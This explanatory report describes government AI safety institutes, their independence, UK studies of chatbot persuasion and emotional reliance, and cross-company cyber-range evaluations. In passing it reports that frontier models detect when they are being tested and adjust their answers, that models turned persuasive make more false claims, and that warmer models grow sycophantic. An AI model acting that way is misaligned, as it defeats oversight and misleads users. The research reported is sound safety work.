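# Government AI safety institutes as producers and funders of independent research

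## What the institutes are and why their research might differ from companies' research

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff study the risks of the most advanced AI systems. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the three and found that all were technical institutions inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

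A government AI safety institute tests AI models, researches how to make them safer, helps write technical standards and exchanges findings with other governments. It cannot fine a company or block the release of a product. The companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also test them and publish research on their risks. A government that pays for a second set of tests needs some reason to think its own staff will study different things or report them differently.

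### How the two institutes began

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, to focus on the most advanced models. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The technology secretary, Donelan (2023), explained in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that the taskforce was becoming a more permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Ministers launched the institute on 2 November, at the end of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government gave it three functions in the founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023): to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The government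 also wrote that the institute was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced the US institute the same week, at the summit on 1 November. The US Department of Commerce's press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In keeping with NIST's role, the institute was to help write standards for testing AI models, keeping them safe and secure, and verifying content made by AI. It was also to give researchers environments in which to test models for new risks. These tasks supported duties that President Biden had given the Commerce Department in an executive order a few days earlier.

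The UK institute therefore began one level closer to a minister than the US institute did. It was a directorate, or division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), while the US institute was inside NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. The UK institute has never been an arm's-length body, the British term for a public body whose daily decisions are separate from ministers, often by statute.

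Andy Burnham, who became prime minister on 20 July 2026, dissolved DSIT, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Responsibility for the UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The UK institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

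By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with an institute of this kind or something close to it, including Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union. The institutes formed an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nine countries and the EU were members at its first meeting, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington research centre.

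### Doing research and paying for it

Most of the institutes' own work involves evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a company uses to stop a model from helping to cause harm. The UK government's founding paper listed four areas for early tests: capabilities that could help criminals or attackers, effects on society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control.

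The tests concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government conceded that the term is contested, and the models it covers change with every major release. To produce useful results before a model reaches the public, the institute needs pre-release access, a company's permission to test the model before launch. In Britain, this access depends on voluntary agreements with the developers, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted in October 2026.

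The UK institute's evaluations do not give a pass or fail result, and the government said from the start that the institute would not certify any system as safe. The technical reason is that a test can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability, but a test that finds nothing may have used the wrong questions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weak points of current AI governance, describes a newer difficulty: frontier models can detect that they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy, and adjust their answers.

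The institutes also research remedies, including alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, written for applicants to one of its grant programmes, sets out two problems. The first is how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. The second is how to stop such actions if alignment fails and a system attempts them.

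That document belongs to the institute's second role, as a funder, in which it gives grants to outside researchers rather than using its own staff. According to *Grants Manager*, a 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, the UK institute had by then run three grant schemes and enabled more than £34 million of research funding in 2025. The US institute began by involving outsiders through a research consortium instead. NIST (2023) called for participants on 2 November 2023 and described the consortium as a core element of the new institute. The founding press release did not include a grant programme.

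Doing research and funding it raise different problems of control. Staff researchers may have privileged access to unreleased models and secret information, but they work in a minister's department. A university group with a grant normally has neither kind of access, and a minister can influence it mainly through the choice of topics and whether the money continues. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warned against overstretching the institute's technical staff and gave "becoming a research funder" as an example of what to avoid. The institute had already set up three funding schemes by then.

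### Three questions about independence

Supporters and critics of the institutes both use the word "independent", often without saying of whom. It covers at least three questions, and the same institute can do well on one and badly on another:

- Can an AI company shape the work or prevent it?
- Can a minister?
- Can the institute publish what it finds?

The institutes are well placed to be independent of companies because neither sells AI and public money pays their staff. But they need access to companies' models, which a company can refuse. Araujo and colleagues reported that critics worry officials will have poor incentives as overseers when they work so closely with companies, under commitments the companies helped to frame. Staff also move between industry and the institutes. The founding paper anticipated secondments from industry, and the AI Security Institute advertises that its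 technical staff of more than 100 includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It could hardly have acquired this expertise otherwise, but some of these people may end up testing a former employer's products.

Independence from ministers is weaker, by design. Ministers decide where the UK institute sits in government and how much money it receives, and the founding paper made long-term funding conditional on continued need. They also take part in senior appointments. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the new unit that drives the government's AI strategy. She had been the prime minister's AI adviser since August 2025, while serving as the institute's chief technology officer, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief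 as interim director*. Such an arrangement gives research findings a short path to the prime minister, but it also makes it harder to distinguish the research body from the government's AI policymaking.

A government reorganisation can disrupt research even when no minister objects to the research. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported that after the reorganisation of July 2026, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how British government works, predicted a loss of focus. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* records that Members of Parliament have also questioned the institute's mandate and independence.

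The evidence on how openly the institutes publish is mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute says in its research agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. It still publishes a substantial amount, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates its accountability as "adequate" because of its evaluation reports, its free testing software, Inspect, and a public report on trends in frontier AI. Together these offer more transparency than any voluntary regime. The US institute published less at first. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Outsiders cannot tell how much remains unpublished in either country, and they cannot easily tell whether a finding was withheld for security, to protect a company's trade secrets or to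 avoid embarrassing a minister.

### Why a state body might study what a company will not

The most familiar argument is that an institute has no product that a finding could hurt. A company that studies whether its chatbot manipulates users may discover something that drives customers away, and its managers decide whether the study goes ahead and whether anyone outside reads it. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government called for tests "independent of commercial pressures" and told the institute to take up research that industry and universities could not or did not pursue. This argument seems right but incomplete, because a government has interests of its own. The same paper promised that the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI, and the Cabinet Office, which is now responsible for the institute, also leads the civil service's use of AI. A finding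 that puts people off AI could therefore be unwelcome to the government.

An institute can also compare rival firms' models. In 2023 a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, mostly inside the companies that had built them. The UK government pointed out that outsiders could not verify the results and that developers' safety research followed no common standard. Because competition law and trade secret protection limit what firms can tell each other, the government proposed the institute as a "trusted intermediary". A company can buy access to a competitor's released model but is much less likely to get access to an unreleased one. The UK institute has agreements with several developers, so it can run the same test on all their models, and in December 2025 it published a single overview of two years of such testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI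 Trends report factsheet* (2025).

The third argument concerns classified knowledge. To judge whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, a tester needs to know which pieces of information are hard to obtain, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The UK government has claimed that only governments can run national security evaluations. Its institute has the links needed to run them. Some of the institute's posts require national security vetting, and in 2025 it appointed as interim director Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Araujo and colleagues wrote more cautiously that institutes "may" have gained from sensitive information held by other agencies. Relying on secret information also makes the research less open, because other scientists cannot repeat the tests.

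Finally, a government answers for harms to the public, including those that no single company has much reason to measure. If conversations with chatbots slowly changed how people vote or whom they trust, most of the harm would fall on society and little of it on any one developer. The founding paper lists psychological harm, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate, alongside weapons and cyber-attacks. Ministers have to explain themselves to Parliament if they miss such a harm, which gives them a motive to look for it, but also to keep quiet about anything they have failed to prevent.

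### What the companies have and the institutes lack

The first argument on the other side is that companies possess the models. Even the institute's founding paper says that its research "will depend on access to frontier AI systems", and Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that the British government has no legal power to compel that access. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in October 2026 that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about how long any arrangement will last. Developers also have access to a model throughout its training, whereas outside testers usually get access near the end, for a limited time and on the company's terms.

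The institutes are also short of computing power and staff. The UK government promised its institute priority access to a publicly funded national computing facility, which the institute shares with other researchers. The UK institute also pays specialists less than the private sector does. Both the UK and US institutes still attracted some well-known researchers. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, joined the US institute, and Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop the idea of checking AI systems by having them debate each other, joined the UK one. But companies employ most of the specialists. "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up," Raimondo said in a speech announcing the US institute, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*.

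Companies also research safety, and they sometimes publish findings that might harm them. Safety evaluations took off in late 2022 and early 2023 within industry and a few non-profit organisations, before either institute existed. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases in which their own AI agents had behaved in unwanted ways. However, companies still choose what to look for and when to disclose what they find.

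The opposing case is strong for tests of unreleased models, which require the developer's consent. It is much weaker for research on how people respond to chatbots already on sale, which mainly requires many volunteers and the money to pay them.

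## UK experiments on persuasion and emotional reliance

The UK institute's staff have run several large experiments on how chatbots change people's beliefs and feelings. They used commercial models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Companies could do little to prevent such work, so it is a fairly good test of whether a state body studies topics that companies do not.

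### The political persuasion study

The largest of these projects studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 large language models. The models ranged in size from one with half a billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which were among the most advanced models in May 2025. The researchers instructed each model to argue for one position on a political issue, drawn from a list of 707 issues on subjects such as healthcare, housing, immigration and tax.

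Participants rated their agreement with three statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with the model for nine minutes on average, and then rated them again. The persuasive effect was the difference, in percentage points, between their average final rating and that of a control group, which had no persuasive conversation.

The effects are differences in average agreement on a 100-point scale, so an effect of ten percentage points does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. The models raised agreement by 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 points when told to use facts and evidence. If the control group averaged 50, these groups would average 58.34 and 60.60. The instruction to use facts and evidence therefore added 2.26 points, which is 27% of 8.34, so "27% more persuasive" and "about two points on a 100-point scale" describe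 the same result. The average also does not show how individuals moved. A rise of 10.60 could come from everyone moving by about that much, or from roughly one person in five moving by 50 points while the others did not move.

The instruction to use facts worked best of the eight that Hackenburg and colleagues tried. Some techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. These included deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's views at length before arguing, and moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values.

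Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training went with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasiveness. Among the commercial models alone, the researchers found no reliable relationship. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The likely cause is a difference in post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. OpenAI does not disclose its post-training methods.

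The researchers then tried post-training designed to make models more persuasive. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference. The other method used a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This increased the persuasive effect of open-weight models by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3 points. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9 and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points. The small model's result is more worrying, because somebody who wanted to spread propaganda could use such a model without passing through any company's safeguards.

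Personal information about the participant, such as age, political party and reasons for holding a view, added just 0.43 points. This offers some reassurance to people worried about messages tailored to individual voters, at least for the methods tested.

The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false statements. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated each one for accuracy. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed closely with the automatic ones. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model increased persuasion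 and reduced accuracy, although accuracy fell by only about two points in the open-weight models.

The falsehoods were not necessarily what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The researchers think models persuade by making many claims, and that claims become less accurate as their number grows. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the AI made about 22 claims in each, and nearly 30% were inaccurate.

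It is unclear how much of this would carry over to ordinary life. A month later, participants who had talked with GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect. However, Hackenburg and colleagues accept that few people may choose to have a long, fact-heavy political conversation with a chatbot without being paid.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The Science study had no human persuaders, so it could not show whether a chatbot persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) that they released in June 2026 and have since revised. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

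The first three experiments again measured agreement with UK policies on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, with instructions to use facts. The researchers tried to give their human opponents a good chance:

- The selected members of the public were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament.
- The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.
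- The canvassers, from a UK fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour.

All of these groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
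| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI also persuaded more people to switch sides. Of those who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of humans.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. After coaching, their persuasive effect was one point higher, which could be due to chance, and the AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

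AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from -1.7 to 1.6). Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while AI without these limits wrote 294 words in less than a second. The limits also reduced AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver, and there is little sign that it argues better sentence for sentence.

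The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that these restrictions, which kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, may have slowed people down. A campaign office with a file of ready answers might do better than the debaters did. But nobody will limit a commercial chatbot to 51 words every minute and a half, so the AI's advantage is real wherever persuasion happens by text.

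The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The experiment tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers recruited from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

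Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between the two is better established, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. The effect of AI on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. Unlike the main experiments, this follow-up was not preregistered, but it still considerably reduces the practical importance of a single conversation. Whether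 repeated conversations would sustain the effect is an open question.

The result also applies only to text between strangers, not to a canvasser the listener can see and hear or a friend the listener trusts. People who volunteer for online studies may differ from people who would never start such a conversation, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is an easier decision than changing a vote. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, to explore how voice AI affects security and society. That work could eventually show whether the findings hold for speech.

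### Companionship and emotional support

The AI Security Institute has also studied people who turn to chatbots for company. Its Frontier AI Trends Report states that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The figure seems to come from a survey of 2,028 adults at the start of the trial described below, though the researchers put it at 33%, just under a third. Only 8% used AI this way weekly, and 4% daily. Most of the users had turned to general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and few had used companionship apps.

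For the same report, the AI Security Institute examined a Reddit forum for users of the companion app CharacterAI. Negative posts rose sharply when the service was down, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. The posts show that some users are strongly attached to the app, but people who post on a fan forum during an outage are unlikely to be typical users.

Better evidence comes from a randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The 2,028 participants were asked to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how strongly the chatbot was steered towards forming a relationship with the user. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest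 were formal and distant. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either their emotional lives or UK politics.

To control the chatbot's warmth, the researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations while it produces an answer. Steering changes the model's internal state at a certain layer from *a* to *a* + *λv*, where *v* is the vector for relationship-seeking. The researchers set the multiplier *λ* at one of five values between -1 (coldest) and +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Steering is also harder for a participant to undo than a written instruction. In simulated tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" easily changed models that had only been told how to behave but had almost no effect on the steered one. The method needs access to a model's internal workings, so the researchers used an open-weight model,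 Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

People liked the warmer versions more at first, rating them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the opening session, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the advantage had fallen to 4 points. Attachment, as reflected in sadness at the end of each week's conversations, increased over the month, and it increased faster with the warmer versions. Averaged over the month, this sadness was 6 points higher with them. Users of the warmer versions also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern that psychologists have studied in addiction.

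The month of conversations brought no measurable benefit. Warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health, and there was no significant difference in loneliness or social connection. Participants who discussed their emotions ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session, the politics group finished the month in better emotional health and the emotional group finished about the same. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month. Kirk and colleagues suspect that emotional conversations use up time without doing direct harm.

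People found the chatbot most attractive, and became most attached to it, when it was moderately warm, at a multiplier of 0.5. At the maximum setting, they began to find it off-putting. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models from 2023 to 2025. Scores rose year by year, and the typical 2025 model corresponded to a multiplier of about 0.28. If that trend continues, ordinary products will approach the level that produced the most attachment in the trial.

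About 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while wanting it more, which Kirk and colleagues call a sign of "dependency formation". They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. The estimate rises to one in 11 when comparing people who discuss their emotions with a warm chatbot to people who discuss politics with a cold one. The pattern is defined by whether people's ratings rose or fell over four weeks and is not a medical diagnosis.

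Some of the attachment could be a response to flattery, because turning up the model's warmth also made it more sycophantic, meaning more ready to tell users what they wanted to hear. In tests outside the trial, its average sycophancy score rose from 37% at a multiplier of -1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though the trial used a narrower range.

The same team argues more broadly that developers should consider how a system and its user change each other over months. In a paper from the AI Security Institute, the team calls this "socioaffective alignment" and asks how to balance a user's immediate wishes against long-term wellbeing. The trial gives a concrete reason for concern, because developers usually train chatbots on people's preferences after a single conversation, when warmth is most appealing.

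### Authors, money and data

The institute carried out these studies with university researchers. The Science paper's authors came from the institute, Oxford, the London School of Economics (LSE), Stanford and MIT, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes the work as a joint study with its Oxford Internet Institute. Several of the authors, including Hackenburg, hold positions at both the institute and Oxford. The 2026 preprint has authors from the institute, Oxford, Stanford and the LSE. Neither paper lists an author from a company that develops frontier models. The institute and Oxford carried out the companionship trial, but two of its authors were also affiliated with Meedan, a technology non-profit, and Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers.

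Public money paid for much of this research. The institute supported the 2026 experiments. For the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge the use of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the British government funds, and a grant to Tappin from the Leverhulme Trust, a charity. All three projects passed review by an ethics committee at Oxford and an internal review at the institute, which therefore had a formal say in whether the experiments went ahead.

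The companies had a smaller influence. The team trained its reward model through a paid OpenAI service and used OpenAI's models to find and check factual claims. If OpenAI had withdrawn access, the researchers could have continued with open-weight models but would have lost much of the comparison with leading products.

The code and replication materials for the Science study are public. The 2026 preprint's code and the data needed to reproduce its results are also public, but only 24 example transcripts are. The institute does not allow researchers to share transcripts with third parties, because they often contain personal data and because somebody could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model. Both reasons are sensible, but the restriction prevents outsiders from reading most of the conversations and judging for themselves what the AI did,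 although they can recalculate the effects.

### What companies have done on the same questions

Supporters of state research can point to OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from the risk categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The first version listed four tracked categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, has three tracked categories.

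OpenAI presented the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Under the new rules, a risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A gradual change in public opinion fits the last test poorly. The company also said it prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

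In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion had disappeared even from the framework's lower tier of risks for further research. He added that similar frameworks at other companies had never included it. If he is right, no leading developer's framework then committed it to measuring how persuasive its models were before release. A prohibition on political manipulation is useful, but it does not measure how well a model could manipulate people if somebody ignored the rule.

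Companies also study these subjects. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly studied the emotional use of ChatGPT, and the same eleven authors produced two papers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* examined how people use the product. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reported a four-week randomised trial of nearly 1,000 people. Kirk and colleagues cite both among the studies that raised concerns about emotional dependence, especially in heavy users. OpenAI therefore helped to publish unwelcome evidence about its main product some months before the institute's own trial appeared. In 2024 Anthropic researchers published *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models*, and a Google DeepMind team wrote about how to reduce the harm from persuasive AI.

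Companies will therefore do some research of this kind, but they would have obvious commercial and legal reasons to hesitate before publishing two of the Science study's results. The study gave rival companies' products the same test and named the ones that made the most false claims. It also trained models to be more persuasive and showed that a cheap one could match a leading commercial product. A university would not have the same reasons to hesitate, and the academic co-authors might have done similar work on a smaller scale without the institute. The government mainly added staff, computing power and the money to pay tens of thousands of participants.

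OpenAI has records of how people use ChatGPT, while the institute has to survey people or pay them to talk to its own chatbot.

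## UK tests that compare models across companies

The persuasion experiments mostly used models that anyone could buy or download. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of dangerous abilities depend more on the companies' cooperation, because the most informative version of a model is often unreleased or runs without its usual safeguards. The institute says it has worked on testing with developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of unreleased safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal safety monitors.

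### How an evaluation works

To evaluate a model, testers give it a task and tools, let it make several attempts and score the results. The task may be answering a single question about a failed laboratory experiment or taking over a simulated company network. For longer tasks, the testers connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run programs, read the output and choose its next step. They also set a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A larger budget lets a model work for longer, and recent models have usually got further when given one.

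AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on research into more than 30 systems. Because models do not give the same answer every time, testers normally ran each task ten times on each model. A model that succeeded three times scored 0.3 on that task. The institute averaged these scores across the tasks and estimated the uncertainty as *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the task scores and *n* is the number of tasks.

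Scoring is easy when a task has one right answer, such as a hidden piece of text the model has to find. The institute uses other language models to mark open-ended answers, which is fast but can introduce errors. It has published a statistical method for checking how reliable this marking is.

The scaffold also affects the result. The institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one used. When two companies publish scores for their own models, some of the difference may therefore come from their scaffolds and token budgets. Using the same set-up for both models removes most of that problem, although a shared scaffold may suit one model better.

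The institute tests models with Inspect, a platform it released as open-source software in April 2024. Inspect handles prompts, tool use, multi-turn conversations and grading by another model. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for sandboxes (isolated environments in which a model can run programs) and Inspect Scout, which helps researchers analyse transcripts of what a model did. Anyone can use the software, including AI companies, universities and other governments, but they may not be able to repeat a particular test because the institute does not release the details of its most sensitive tasks.

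### From "The Last Ones" to "Zero Energy"

The institute's simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The hardest normally require a human with at least ten years' experience. No model could complete one of these expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

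Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attacker may have to combine dozens of steps across many machines. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that public challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI, and did little to represent a defender's monitoring. The institute therefore began to build its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers.

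The UK institute's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and testers count how many steps a model completes. With a limit of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete the full attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

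By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to CyberScoop. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before.

With so few attempts, the difference between six and three could easily be due to chance. On the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, the two models scored almost the same, with 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. The institute inferred that recent gains in cyber capability were not limited to one family of models, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute also thinks these abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming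 and autonomy. If that is right, models can become capable of hacking without being trained for it, and other developers' models will probably reach the same level.

The common measure also made it easier to see that two companies had made different release decisions about models with similar abilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* pointed out that OpenAI had just released GPT-5.5, while Mythos was still unreleased.

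The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects, because it had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute acknowledged that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, so it built harder ranges.

It published results from the hardest of these, "Zero Energy", on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* explains that the institute built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the design. Zero Energy has stronger protection than The Last Ones, including automated security software, and its builders did not plant a route to the target. The testers told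 each model to take control of the research part of the network and gave it no hints. A run counted as a success if the model produced one specific administrator credential.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
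| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. Its median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run. The institute had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, told The Guardian.

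The result comes with several caveats, most of which the institute set out itself:

- The models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the public versions would behave differently.
- Nobody was defending the network. The automated protection had no security team behind it, and neither a human nor an AI responded to the intrusion.
- The testers had turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation.
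- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.
- A network misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no login credentials.

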